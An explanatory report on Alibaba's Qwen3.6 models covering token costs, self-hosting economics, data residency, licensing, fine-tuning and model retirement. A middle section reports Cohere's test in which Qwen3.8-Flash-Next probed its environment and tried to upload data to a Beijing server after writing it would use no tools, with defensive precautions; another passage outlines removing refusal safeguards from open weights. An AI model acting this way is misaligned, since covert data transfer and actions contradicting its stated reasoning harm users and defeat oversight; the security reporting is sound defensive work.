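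A cheaper model saves money only if it succeeds often enough. If every attempt cost as much as the uncached session above, each solved task would cost CNY 9.60 on Flash and CNY 10.10 on Plus, based on Alibaba's SkillsBench scores (28.7% for the 35B-A3B, 45.7% for Plus). Flash's 40% discount would almost disappear, even before counting the time someone spends checking failed work. On SWE-bench Pro, where the two models' scores are closer, Flash would still be clearly cheaper, at CNY 5.60 per solved task compared with CNY 8.10 for Plus.

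The same reasoning shows when Max-Preview was worth its price. A session cost CNY 16.10 more on Max-Preview than on Plus. Its success rate on SkillsBench was 9.9 percentage points higher, so each additional success cost about CNY 163, or about CNY 43 with a perfect cache. That could be a good deal if a failure would waste half an hour of a specialist's time. Max-Preview was hard to justify for ordinary code repair, because its lead on SWE-bench Pro was only 0.7 points and each additional success would have cost about CNY 2,300 without the cache and CNY 600 with it.

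### What it costs to run an open model

People who run a model themselves pay for the machine's time instead of for tokens:

cost per million output tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second)

If a machine costs $2 an hour (an assumed round figure) and generates 50 tokens a second, about what one user got from the 27B on a high-end graphics card, a million output tokens cost $11.11, more than Max-Preview cost. At 1,000 tokens a second, they cost $0.56, less than Alibaba charges for any of the models.

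The higher speed is realistic only when the machine answers many requests at once, as in kyaky's test of the 35B-A3B with 16 simultaneous requests. A single user cannot normally keep such a machine busy, because people pause to read the code and the agent pauses while tests run. A session that lasts an hour, including these pauses, costs $2 on the rented machine, compared with $0.78 on Max-Preview and $0.15 on Flash with caching.

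On a busy server, writing the session's 50,000 output tokens uses the equivalent of 50 seconds of machine time, which costs about 3 cents. The machine also has to read the input. If it keeps each conversation's KV cache, it reads only the 90,000 new tokens, which takes 18 seconds at an assumed 5,000 tokens a second and brings the total to about 4 cents. Without the cache, it would have to read all 2 million tokens, and the session would cost about 25 cents.

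Published estimates of self-hosting costs do not all count the same hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar*, which compares chips running an older Qwen model, notes that some of its cost figures count only the chips that generate output, or only those that process input. These figures look low next to those for a complete server, so a buyer who relies on them may underestimate the bill.

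Idle time can cancel the server's advantage. A machine that can write 1,000 tokens a second but is busy only 10% of the day averages 100, so its output costs $5.56 per million tokens. The formula should therefore use the average speed over all the hours the customer pays for, rather than the highest speed in a test.

Someone who already owns a suitable computer pays only for electricity. A laptop that draws 100 watts uses about 2 cents of electricity an hour at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. Migdał got 32 tokens a second from the 27B on a MacBook with multi-token prediction. At that speed, a million output tokens take almost nine hours and cost about 17 cents. If the user buys a $3,000 computer for this purpose and runs the model for 500 hours a year over three years, the computer costs $2 an hour before electricity, the same as the rented one.

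### Open models on other companies' servers

The Apache 2.0 licence lets any company run the open models and charge for access. Customers of these companies get the advantages of a busy server without needing enough requests of their own to keep one busy. OpenRouter offers the 35B-A3B from several of these companies and sends each request to one of them.

In September 2026, DeepInfra, a hosting company, charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.95 per million output tokens. Priority service cost 50% more, and the "flex" tier cost 20% less. In July, Doubleword's prices per million tokens ranged from $0.07 for input and $0.50 for output on its cheapest tier to $0.14 and $1.00 for real-time answers.

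| 35B-A3B | Input (US$ per million) | Output (US$ per million) | Coding session, no cache (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubleword, standard | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| DeepInfra, flex | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DeepInfra, normal | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Doubleword, real time | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Alibaba in Singapore, as Flash | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.58 |
| Alibaba in Singapore, as 35B-A3B | 0.375 | 2.25 | 0.86 |

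DeepInfra's normal price for the session is less than half of Flash's and less than a third of what Alibaba charges for the 35B-A3B under its own name. With a perfect cache, however, Flash costs $0.15, the lowest price in the table. The cheapest option for a long agent session therefore depends on whether caching works and whether the host offers a discount for it.

Prices for the 27B vary less. In August, Artificial Analysis found four hosts, with average prices per million tokens of $0.59 at SiliconFlow, $0.61 at DeepInfra, and $0.90 at both Novita and Alibaba. SiliconFlow was also the slowest, with a 61% gap between it and the fastest host. The two cheapest hosts use 8-bit weights, which should make little difference to quality.

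These averages assume seven cached tokens and two new input tokens for every output token. On the same basis, Artificial Analysis gives an average of $0.43 for Plus, which is less than any host's price for the 27B. The share of output tokens in this mix is about four times that in the coding session, so an agent's average cost per token should be lower.

The 27B was also expensive for its size. Artificial Analysis compares Alibaba's prices of $0.60 and $3.60 with medians of $0.14 and $0.32 for open models of similar size. Its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, is much cheaper. OpenRouter listed it at $0.02 and $0.50 around September, which would reduce the cost of the whole session to about 7 cents. Someone who wants a hosted 27-billion-parameter model has little reason to choose the April version unless they have already tested it for a particular job.

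Closed models do not face the same competition. LLM Gateway discounted Max-Preview by 20% in April, but the model still ran on Alibaba's servers. A reseller can lower its price by giving up margin or passing on a promotion, but it cannot host the model itself at a lower cost.

### How much work justifies a server?

A $2-an-hour machine costs $48 a day. The table shows how many coding sessions it would have to handle each day to match various hosted prices, assuming it runs the 35B-A3B at 1,000 tokens a second and reads only new input. Each session then takes 68 seconds of machine time.

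| Hosted alternative | Price per session (US$) | Sessions a day to break even | Share of the day the machine is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Preview, cached | 0.78 | 61 | 5% |
| DeepInfra, normal | 0.25 | 194 | 15% |
| Doubleword, standard | 0.17 | 291 | 23% |
| Flash, cached | 0.15 | 318 | 25% |

The comparison with Max-Preview is fair only for tasks that the smaller model can do equally well. A company would need roughly 200 to 300 sessions a day to break even against the same model on other servers. Renting the machine for only eight working hours would cut the cost to $16 and the break-even point against Flash to 106 sessions, but requests that arrive together might have to wait. Someone also has to maintain the server, and one hour of an engineer's time a day could cost more than the machine.

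Most individuals and small teams will therefore pay less for a hosted model. For long agent sessions, Flash or Plus with caching is a good starting point. For short requests that share little text, DeepInfra or Doubleword is cheaper. Running a model locally makes financial sense for someone who already owns the computer and can accept slower answers. A rented server makes sense for a company with a steady stream of work, especially if it can fill quiet hours with non-urgent jobs, such as processing documents overnight.

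## Who can inspect, change or withdraw each model?

Alibaba controlled Max-Preview until it withdrew the model, probably on 9 or 10 October 2026, less than six months after its release. It kept the weights, stored customers' requests and could update the model without changing its name. People who downloaded Qwen3.6-27B or Qwen3.6-35B-A3B can examine, modify and keep their copies indefinitely, and Alibaba cannot withdraw or repair those copies.

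### Where Alibaba stores and processes requests

Customers of Model Studio, Alibaba's API service, choose a region, where Alibaba stores their data, and a deployment scope, which determines where it may run the model. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and service deployment scopes*, the chosen region stores each request and forwards it in encrypted form to a computer within the scope. That computer runs the model and sends the answer back to the region, which stores it before passing it on to the customer.

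A company can therefore store its data in Germany while a computer on another continent processes it. The Singapore region's "International" scope covers the whole world except mainland China, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* of 1 April 2026. The "Global" scope has no such exception. The table combines these rules with Alibaba Cloud's September 2026 price list.

| Region and scope | Requests stored in | Model runs in | Max-Preview | Plus |
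|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, Chinese mainland | Beijing | Mainland China only | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore, International | Singapore | Anywhere except mainland China | Yes | Yes |
| Virginia, Frankfurt or Tokyo, Global | The chosen region | Anywhere | No | Yes |
| Virginia, Frankfurt or Tokyo, local | The chosen region | The US, the EU or Japan, respectively | No | No |

Customers could keep Max-Preview requests out of mainland China by using Singapore, but they could not choose which country processed the requests. A company that had to process data within the EU could use neither Max-Preview nor Plus. The price list offered an EU-only scope for some older models, including Qwen3-Max.

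When an American customer used Plus through Virginia, Alibaba stored the requests in the United States but could process them anywhere, and its documentation did not rule out mainland China. Using Plus through Singapore cost more but excluded processing in mainland China.

### What Alibaba may do with the requests

Alibaba Cloud says it "will never use your data for model training" and that it encrypts the data customers send. On another page, it also rules out using API requests and answers for "optimization". Customers can't check these promises from outside, so they have to trust the company, as with any other hosted model.

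The rules are looser for trial features, which let people try a model on the platform before paying for it. Under its terms, Alibaba Cloud collects what trial users enter and what the model produces, and it warns users to leave out personal information. Users may use the output only to evaluate the model, so a programmer who copied code the model generated during a trial into a commercial product would be breaking the terms. "Preview" describes a model's status rather than a trial feature, so paid API calls to Max-Preview appear to have come under the ordinary terms.

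Qwen Code is a programming assistant from the Qwen team. Under its *Terms of Service and Privacy Notice*, whether prompts are used for training depends on how the user signs in. Qwen's privacy policy applies to people who sign in with a Qwen account, and Alibaba Cloud's applies to subscribers of its Coding Plan. For people who use an API key, the policy of the company that issued the key applies. The same 27B model can therefore come with Alibaba's terms, DeepInfra's terms, or no outside terms if it runs on the user's own computer.

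### What running a model locally does and does not protect

A prompt to a local model does not have to leave the machine, because the weights are a file of numbers and cannot send data. If the model runs as an agent, however, data can leave the machine, because the agent's scaffold runs the commands that the model writes, and some commands transfer files over the internet.

Agents built on Max-Preview carried the same risk, since the model ran on Alibaba's servers but its commands usually ran on the customer's machine. A local model allows a stronger defence because its owner can disconnect the machine from the internet completely, whereas an agent that uses a hosted model needs a connection to at least the host.

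In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that a downloaded copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba had released in August, tried to send data out. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* argues that, contrary to common belief, data can leave a company's building even if the company runs the weights on its own servers. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, describes the model as an MoE with 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, and an early preview of the architecture planned for Qwen4. It is therefore distinct from the open Qwen3.6 models and much larger than either of them.

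Cohere was running the model on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives agents typical security analysis tasks. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to write a rule for detecting attacks in which someone downloads a malicious program with curl, a command-line file transfer tool, and then runs it. Instead, the model listed the machine's temporary files, checked which transfer tools were installed and read the network settings. It then used curl to try to upload a short test text to a storage container, or "bucket", on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

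The test environment had no internet connection, so the upload failed. Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the upload contained only the test text, not the file list or network settings the model had just read. The model wrote a correct rule when Cohere gave it the same task again.

Cohere said this behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports Cohere's calculation that a service handling 10 million actions a week could have up to 100 such attempts. If each request in the 40-request coding session used above to compare prices led to one action, there would be one attempt in 2,500 sessions at Cohere's upper limit. For a company running 200 sessions a day, that is one attempt about every 12 or 13 days. The rate could be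 quite different in ordinary programming, because Cohere measured it in its own evaluations and this task was about file transfers.

### What could explain the upload

Cohere then tested whether the upload was a fluke. It gave the model the beginning of its own earlier record, followed by an unfinished command, and had it complete the line hundreds of times at each step. In 23 to 36% of cases, the model filled in 169.254.169.254. Programs on a cloud server can use this address to get information about the server, sometimes including its access credentials. An Alibaba Cloud address was the most common of the other destinations, but the 64 addresses the model produced also included Amazon and Microsoft servers and made-up placeholders.

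Cohere had already supplied part of a network command, so these percentages measure where the model would send data once it had started to do so, not how often it would start on its own.

Security specialists quoted by Franzen suggested that the model was testing a harmless version of the attack to see what its rule would have to detect. A person doing this job would normally do the same. But the explanation fits only loosely, because the rule was about downloading and running a program, and the model uploaded a text.

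The behaviour seems more likely to be left over from training. If Alibaba trained the model in environments where agents routinely saved files to Alibaba Cloud, the model could occasionally do the same where it makes no sense. This would explain why the behaviour is so rare and why the upload contained nothing useful. Cohere accepts this explanation as possible, and Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, considers it likely.

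There is no evidence that Alibaba deliberately built in the behaviour. When Franzen sent a request to the bucket, Alibaba Cloud replied that the bucket did not exist. It may have existed when Cohere ran the test, but Cohere has not established who, if anyone, controlled it.

Cohere competes with Alibaba for business customers and presents itself as a safer choice for governments, which gives it a reason to publicize the result. It has published the record of only one upload attempt, and that record ends before the command's result. It has not published the same test for its own models or for others such as DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss, so it is unknown whether Qwen is unusual.

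Franzen asked Alibaba and the Qwen team for comment, but Alibaba had not responded by 27 October. Cornelißen reports that the technology site The Register also got no answer. According to AsiaOne, the company was not immediately available outside office hours.

*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Cohere's Nick Frosst as saying that Qwen models in general "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". His claim is broader than the published test, which covered one model released four months after the Qwen3.6 models. If the cause lies in Alibaba's training environments, earlier models might behave the same way, but someone would have to test them to find out. Any security team could test the 27B and 35B-A3B, because their weights are public.

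The same precautions make sense whichever explanation is right. Cornelißen recommends blocking all outgoing connections by default and allowing only those that the task needs, such as the site from which the agent installs software packages. He also advises blocking the 169.254.169.254 address and logging every command, including the blocked ones. He recommends turning off the Linux feature that the model used in a Cohere test to try to gain administrator rights within an isolated part of the system. Reading the model's reasoning is not enough, since in this case the model did the opposite of what it had written there. These precautions are not urgent for people who only chat with a local model, because without tools it cannot upload anything.

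### What the Apache licence allows

The Apache License 2.0 covers both open Qwen3.6 models and gives everyone a permanent, worldwide right to use, copy, change and redistribute them free of charge, including in commercial products. The licence is irrevocable, so anyone who complies with it can keep using the April weights even if Alibaba chooses stricter terms for later models. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for example, under its own Qwen Community License.

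The licence's main conditions apply to people who pass the model on. They must include a copy of the licence, mark the files they have changed and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. The licence does not require anyone to publish their changes, so a bank could train the 27B on its internal code and keep the result private, and a software company could sell a modified version as a closed product.

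The licence also covers any of the contributors' patents that the work would otherwise infringe, but anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent loses this protection. Users get no right to use the Qwen name for their products and no warranty if the model causes damage. The licence does not ban any particular uses, although the law still applies.

Open weights do not include the training data. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen/Wan*, a disclosure statement from January 2026, describes the data for its models only in broad categories, such as public internet pages, material from partners, work by paid contractors and text generated by other models. Outsiders therefore cannot retrain an open Qwen model from scratch, check whether its training data included benchmark answers, or trace strange behavior, such as the attempted upload, to its source.

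### What it takes to change a model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A company might use a few thousand of its own support conversations to teach a model its products and tone.

Changing all the weights takes far more memory than running the model. A common method stores each weight and its latest correction at 16 bits, plus a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages at 32 bits each. This adds up to 16 bytes per parameter:

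- **27B:** 27 billion × 16 = 432 GB
- **35B-A3B:** 35 billion × 16 = 560 GB

Training the 27B would need at least six 80 GB data-center cards, and the training texts need more memory on top of that. The 35B-A3B needs more despite its small number of active parameters, because the training software has to keep track of every expert.

Most people use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional tables:

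W′ = W + BA

W is an original table of weights, and B and A are two narrow tables whose product has the same dimensions as W. If W is 5,120 × 5,120, it has 26.2 million weights. If B is 5,120 × 16 and A is 16 × 5,120, together they have 163,840, or 0.6% as many. The software needs the extra training memory only for B and A. The 27B model can then fit on a single 80 GB card at 16 bits, and a 4-bit copy may fit on a 24 or 32 GB graphics card if the training texts are short.

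Alibaba Cloud's overview of regions lists hosted fine-tuning only for Beijing, so a company elsewhere would have to send its training examples to mainland China. Customers could influence Max-Preview through instructions, examples and tools but had no access to its weights.

### What outsiders can study

People can study some aspects of a hosted model by sending it questions and reading the answers. To find out how the model produces those answers, researchers need the vectors that pass from layer to layer. The 27B has 64 layers, each of which produces a vector of 5,120 numbers per token, for a total of 327,680. Storing all of these numbers at 16 bits each for a 10,000-token text would take about 6.6 GB.

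To find out why the model refuses some requests, researchers could record the model's internal vectors for many requests it refuses and many it answers, then calculate the average difference between the two groups. If subtracting that difference while the model is running stops it refusing, they have found something that helps cause the refusals. This experiment is impossible through an ordinary API because it returns only text and, at most, the probabilities of a few likely tokens.

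Migdał, Red Hat AI and NVIDIA needed the weights Alibaba had published for the open Qwen3.6 models to run their quantization tests. Outsiders cannot determine even the size of the closed Max-Preview model.

### How Alibaba retires models

Alibaba Cloud's *Model decommissioning policy* promises at least three months' notice before a stable model is shut down, but only 14 days for a preview model. From the day of the notice, new users cannot access the model, and Alibaba may gradually lower the number of requests and tokens it accepts per minute. A heavily used product could therefore exceed these limits before the shutdown date, after which every request fails.

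Two weeks is not much time to replace a model in a working product. Changing the model's name in the code takes minutes, but developers also have to check that the new model follows their instructions, uses their tools correctly and does not cost too much. Newer models can also be worse at some tasks, as Qwen3.7-Max's lower score on SWE-bench Verified showed.

A hosted model can also change while it remains available. Alibaba Cloud tells customers who want a fixed version to choose a "snapshot", which has a date in its name. It typically keeps a snapshot until one month after the next one comes out. In September, the price list included snapshots of Plus and Flash but none of Max-Preview, so customers could not go back to an earlier version of Max-Preview if its answers changed. According to its policy, Alibaba also updates preview models more often than stable ones.

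### When Max-Preview disappeared

OpenRouter lists 9 October as the end date for Max-Preview. This fits Alibaba's policy page, which lists 10 October as the retirement date for a group of models without naming them. The dates may differ because 9 October is the model's last day of availability, or because of the time difference between China and the United States. Under the policy, Alibaba should have given notice by 26 September.

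By late November, Artificial Analysis listed the model as deprecated, gave no price for it and recommended Qwen3.7-Max instead. Its page for the model contains no speed measurements, so the statement there that the firm still tests the model's performance every 18 hours is probably a standard notice for old models rather than evidence of a working service.

Alibaba's September price list has no stable version of Qwen3.6-Max, so customers who had built on the preview had to move to a different model, such as Plus or a newer Max. Some previews last longer. Qwen3-Max-Preview, from an older generation, was on Alibaba's list in April and still for sale in September.

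The open models do not depend on Alibaba's hosting decisions. If Alibaba stopped hosting the 27B, customers could move to another host or run it themselves, and a model with the same weights should behave much the same. Anyone who relies on a downloaded model should still keep their own copy of the weights and the software that runs them, in case a website removes the files or a new version of the software causes problems.

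Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware is also responsible for keeping it available. Alibaba Cloud promises that its recommended type of API address will work 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. The owner of a single server has no such promise, and a broken graphics card could stop work for days.

### Who can prevent misuse and fix faults

A company that hosts a model can check what people use it for. Qwen Cloud, a platform that offers Qwen models through an API, says it automatically screens every request and answer for harmful or illegal content. A host can also block an account, add a filter when someone finds a new way around the model's safeguards, or replace the model with a corrected version. All customers get the fix at once, whether they want it or not.

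Filters of this kind do not come with the weights. A company that builds a public chatbot on the 27B has to add its own or rely entirely on what the model learned in training. Safety tests that send dangerous requests to a hosted model measure the model and the host's filter together. A good result may come mostly from the filter, so it may not apply to a downloaded copy of the same model.

People can also remove the safeguards in the weights. They can fine-tune the model on examples in which it complies with harmful requests, or they can find and subtract whatever leads it to refuse, using the method described above that also helps researchers understand refusals. The Apache licence does not forbid this, and Alibaba has no technical way to prevent it once someone has the file.

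Alibaba also cannot recall a faulty model. People had downloaded Qwen3.8-Flash-Next more than three million times by the end of October, according to Cornelißen, and others had published quantized and modified versions. If Alibaba found the cause of the attempted upload and released a corrected model, every user would have to replace their copy, and some would never hear about the new version.

Alibaba's six benchmarks for Max-Preview measure how well a model programs and completes tasks. They don't help to judge its safety because they don't test whether it refuses dangerous requests or ignores malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Outside researchers can still run such safety tests on the two open models and repeat one another's work on exactly the same weights. They have not been able to test Max-Preview since Alibaba shut it down.

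## Why did Alibaba keep its larger models closed, and was that new?

Alibaba had already kept its top models closed, offering the Max models only as a hosted service since January 2025, 15 months before Max-Preview. With Qwen3.6, it kept more of its range closed. The largest open Qwen3.6 model has 35 billion parameters, while the largest open model in the previous generation has 397 billion.

Alibaba's executives have talked to investors about revenue from hosted models and open models as a way to win cloud customers. Either of these, or competition from other Chinese companies, could explain the split between open and closed models. The releases since April help test these explanations, because Alibaba opened a Max model in August 2026 and then kept the next one closed in November.

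### Open and closed models by generation

The table covers general-purpose language models. The "top model" is the one that Alibaba presented as its most capable.

| Generation | Top model | Its weights | Largest open model | Licence of the open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Max (January 2025) | Closed | Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba's own |
| Qwen3 | Qwen3-Max (September 2025) | Closed | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Apache 2.0 |
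| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5-Plus (February 2026) | Probably open, as the 397B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Permissive |
| Qwen3.6 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview (April 2026) | Closed | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7 | Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026) | Closed | None reported | – |
| Qwen3.8 | Qwen3.8-Max (August 2026) | Open, with fewer features | Qwen3.8-Max | Custom |
| Qwen4 | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Closed | None at launch, smaller ones promised | – |

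The entry for Qwen3.5's licence is vague because its source is Machine Herald's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Topping Six Coding Benchmarks*, a machine-written article that calls the licences permissive without naming them.

Alibaba's top closed model was not always better than its best open one. Qwen3-Max had a trillion parameters, but *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* reports that it scored just behind the open Qwen3-235B-A22B on the Intelligence Index, possibly because Alibaba had not yet released a reasoning version of Qwen3-Max.

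Alibaba released the reasoning version, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, in January 2026. Caixin's *Alibaba Sets Sights on ChatGPT and Gemini With New AI Model* (2026) reports that the company claimed the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on several benchmarks. Businesses could use it through the API.

### Was Max-Preview the first closed flagship?

Some reports said that keeping the larger models closed was new. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, wrote that with Max-Preview, Alibaba had "for the first time" released its most powerful model as a closed product. AI Central, a newsletter, dated the change to September 2025 and called Qwen3-Max the first major Alibaba model to launch without open weights. Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Hits 1 Trillion Parameters But Drops Open Source Access* also treated the Qwen3-Max preview as a break with tradition.

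All three dates are too late, because Alibaba's flagship model was already closed in February 2025. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described Qwen2.5-Max to investors that month as "our flagship AI foundation model", according to a MarketBeat transcript (2025), and *Alibaba Qwen 2.5* notes that the model was closed. *Qwen3 Goes Big* also pointed out at the time that Alibaba's other Max models had no downloadable weights.

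The mistake is easy to make because most Qwen models are open, including the largest one Alibaba released in February 2026. Anyone who compared Max-Preview only with that model would have seen a sudden switch from open to closed.

A similar mistake appeared in November in a summary line of *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026), which contrasts Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships" as if those had all been open. Qwen3.8-Max was open and Qwen3.5-Plus probably was, but Alibaba kept the other four closed.

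### What changed in April

Alibaba does not seem to have opened a larger Qwen3.6 model after April. In May, *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* listed only the 27B and the 35B-A3B as the generation's open models. The largest open model was therefore about an eleventh the size of the previous generation's largest.

The hosted Plus models make the change clearer. Qwen3.5-Plus was very probably the hosted form of the open Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, although a short news item and a matching parameter count do not prove it. On 16 February 2026, gmt8press' *Qwen3.5-Plus reaches the peak of the world's strongest open-source model* (2026) reported that Alibaba had open-sourced a model called Qwen3.5-Plus with less than 40% as many parameters as Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max has a trillion parameters, so the new model would have fewer than 400 billion, and the 397B is just under that limit. Alibaba later gave one model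 two names in the same way, calling the hosted version Qwen3.6-Flash and the open version 35B-A3B.

If so, anyone could download the model behind Plus in February but not the one behind Plus in April. Alibaba had previously closed only the Max tier, but with Qwen3.6 it closed Plus as well and left Flash open.

Qwen3.6-Plus may be a further-trained version of the 397B, because the two generations of the 35B-A3B share the same layout. This is a guess, since Alibaba has not disclosed the size of Qwen3.6-Plus. If the guess is right, Alibaba already had an updated 397B and chose not to publish it.

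The change also went beyond text models. AI Central reports that Alibaba launched three closed models within three days around the release of Qwen3.6-Plus. One was an upgrade to its image generator, and another was Qwen3.5-Omni, which works with several kinds of media. In 2025, Alibaba had published the weights of an earlier Omni model, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, under the Apache 2.0 license.

The new 27B model beat the old 397B model at agentic coding, so programmers lost less than you would expect from the parameter counts. People who needed the larger model's broader knowledge could keep using the February version but could not download an improved one.

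### How Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max closed in May. In early August, however, it offered Qwen3.8-Max as a hosted model and promised to publish the weights the following week, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. Wu told investors on 20 August that the company had published them "last week". Lv (2026), in *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, called the move a change of business strategy.

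The model is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the hosted version accepts images and video and has a context window of a million tokens, while the downloadable version takes only text and has a shorter context window.

The licence resembles the MIT licence, a short and very permissive one, but adds conditions for large commercial users:

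- Anyone whose use of the model exceeds 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit Qwen.
- Anyone who sells access to the model, or a coding assistant built on it, needs a separate licence from Alibaba once revenue exceeds $50 million a year.

Neither condition would apply to a small software company that built the model into its product. A chat app with 150 million monthly users would have to name Qwen, and a hosting company that earned $60 million a year from the model would have to negotiate with Alibaba. Qwen3.8-27B and both open Qwen3.6 models are under Apache 2.0, so the hosting company could offer those without negotiating.

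The second condition mainly affects companies that compete with Alibaba's hosted service. Its threshold is low for that business. In August, Alibaba's model and application services had annualized revenue of more than CNY 16 billion ($2.4 billion), about 47 times the threshold. Small hosts can still undercut Alibaba, but a large cloud company needs its permission.

Few people could run the model themselves in any case. At 16 bits per weight, its 2.4 trillion parameters take up 4.8 TB, which would fill sixty 80 GB data-center cards. A 4-bit version would still need at least 15 cards for the weights alone, plus memory for a cache. Most users would therefore have to use either Alibaba's servers or another company's.

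### Why Qwen4-Max did not follow

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without releasing its weights. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters in total, the same as Qwen3.8-Max, but uses 71 billion per token, a quarter fewer. Like the hosted version of Qwen3.8-Max, it accepts images and video, with a limit of a million tokens.

Alibaba did promise to open other models of the generation. It plans to release the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models one after another, according to two Chinese news reports, 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026) and 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. Alibaba made a similar promise of "smaller-scale variants" in April, when it launched the closed Qwen3.6-Plus.

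The line between Alibaba's free and paid models will depend on how large "medium-sized" turns out to be. If Alibaba opens a Qwen4 model with several hundred billion parameters, the line will be back where it was in February, but if the open models stop at about 35 billion, it will be where it was in April.

In September, IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026) reported that Alibaba had opened the next generation's architecture early with Qwen3.8-Flash. Alibaba said the design cut training costs by almost 90%. So the company was willing to show competitors how it builds an efficient model, though it later withheld the weights of the largest one. Those weights also depend on the training data, computing time and fine-tuning, which a competitor cannot copy from a description of the architecture.

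### The case that Alibaba wanted revenue

On 19 March 2026, two weeks before the release of Qwen3.6-Plus, Alibaba (2026) described its "model as a service" business as "a new engine driving cloud business growth". In this business, Alibaba hosts the models, and customers pay for tokens instead of renting computers and running a model themselves.

On that day's call with investors, Wu said he expected hosted models to become the cloud unit's largest product, according to the machine transcript in Moomoo's *Alibaba Group Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call*. He also set a goal of more than $100 billion a year in external revenue from cloud and AI within five years. Token use on Model Studio had grown sixfold in three months.

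Alibaba had just reorganized to support that goal. Its new Alibaba Token Hub group combined the laboratory that develops its models with the businesses that sell access to them and build applications on them. Wu argued that only the strongest models would persuade companies in many industries to adopt the hosted service. If that is right, Alibaba has the most to lose from releasing the weights of its strongest model, because customers who could get it from another host would have less reason to come to Alibaba.

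On the next call, in May, Alibaba said it expected annualized revenue from model and application services to reach CNY 10 billion by June and CNY 30 billion by the end of the year, according to Futu's *阿里巴巴2026財年Q4業績直播(即時傳譯)*, another machine transcript. An executive said that most of this revenue came from Alibaba's own models and that hosted models had a higher gross margin than rented computing power. Alibaba had raised its token prices, and customers were still waiting for access.

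A large loss also gave Alibaba's managers a reason to charge for whatever customers would pay for. The division that contains its model laboratories, the Qwen app and the office product QwenWork lost CNY 13.9 billion between April and June, before items such as interest and tax. Part of that went on running and advertising the app rather than developing models.

*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* concludes that Alibaba wanted its best models to produce revenue rather than reach as many people as possible. Two events in spring 2026 fit this explanation. Alibaba ended the free tier of its programming assistant, Qwen Code, according to crypto.news, and the leadership of the Qwen team changed.

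The end of free access to Qwen Code is better evidence than the change in leadership. Every free session used computing power that Alibaba could have sold, at a time when it had too little. People leave companies for many reasons. The change in leadership might help explain why the open models shrank, but not why Alibaba closed its Max models, because it had been doing that since January 2025.

### Can Alibaba earn money from open models too?

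Wu's comments on the 20 August call complicate this explanation. He said that open models increase demand for Alibaba's cloud services and create a "virtuous cycle", according to StatementDog's transcript, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Alibaba had just published Qwen3.8-Max, so he had every reason to present the decision as good business, but the argument makes sense for a company that sells computing power.

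A bank that downloads an open Qwen model to control its own copy still needs machines to run it, and storage and databases for the agents it builds. If the bank rents these from Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba earns money without selling any tokens. In August, model and application services accounted for at most about a third of Alibaba's AI revenue, and much of the rest came from rented computing power.

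Alibaba also hosts other companies' models. According to StatementDog's summary of the questions and answers, Alibaba's own models still brought in more than half of its hosted-model revenue in August, but outside models contributed a considerable share. Gross margins on the two were similar. So when a customer prefers a competitor's open model but runs it on Alibaba's servers, Alibaba loses less than a company that only develops models would.

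Alibaba's chips may have been another reason to open a very large model. Wu said that Alibaba Cloud's new system of linked Zhenwu M890 processors could efficiently run models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and that both Qwen3.8-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3 were already running on it. A model that most companies cannot run on their own machines helps sell such a system, but Wu did not say that this was why Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max.

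The results after August show no sign that opening the model hurt sales:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue from AI products (CNY billion) | Growth on previous quarter | Share of external cloud revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 9.0 | – | 30% |
| April to June | 12.4 | 38% | 35% |
| July to September | 17.9 | 44% | 49% |

The last share is a percentage of recurring revenue only, so it is not fully comparable with the other two. It comes from 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the November call. On that call, Wu repeated the goal of $100 billion a year in external cloud revenue for 2030.

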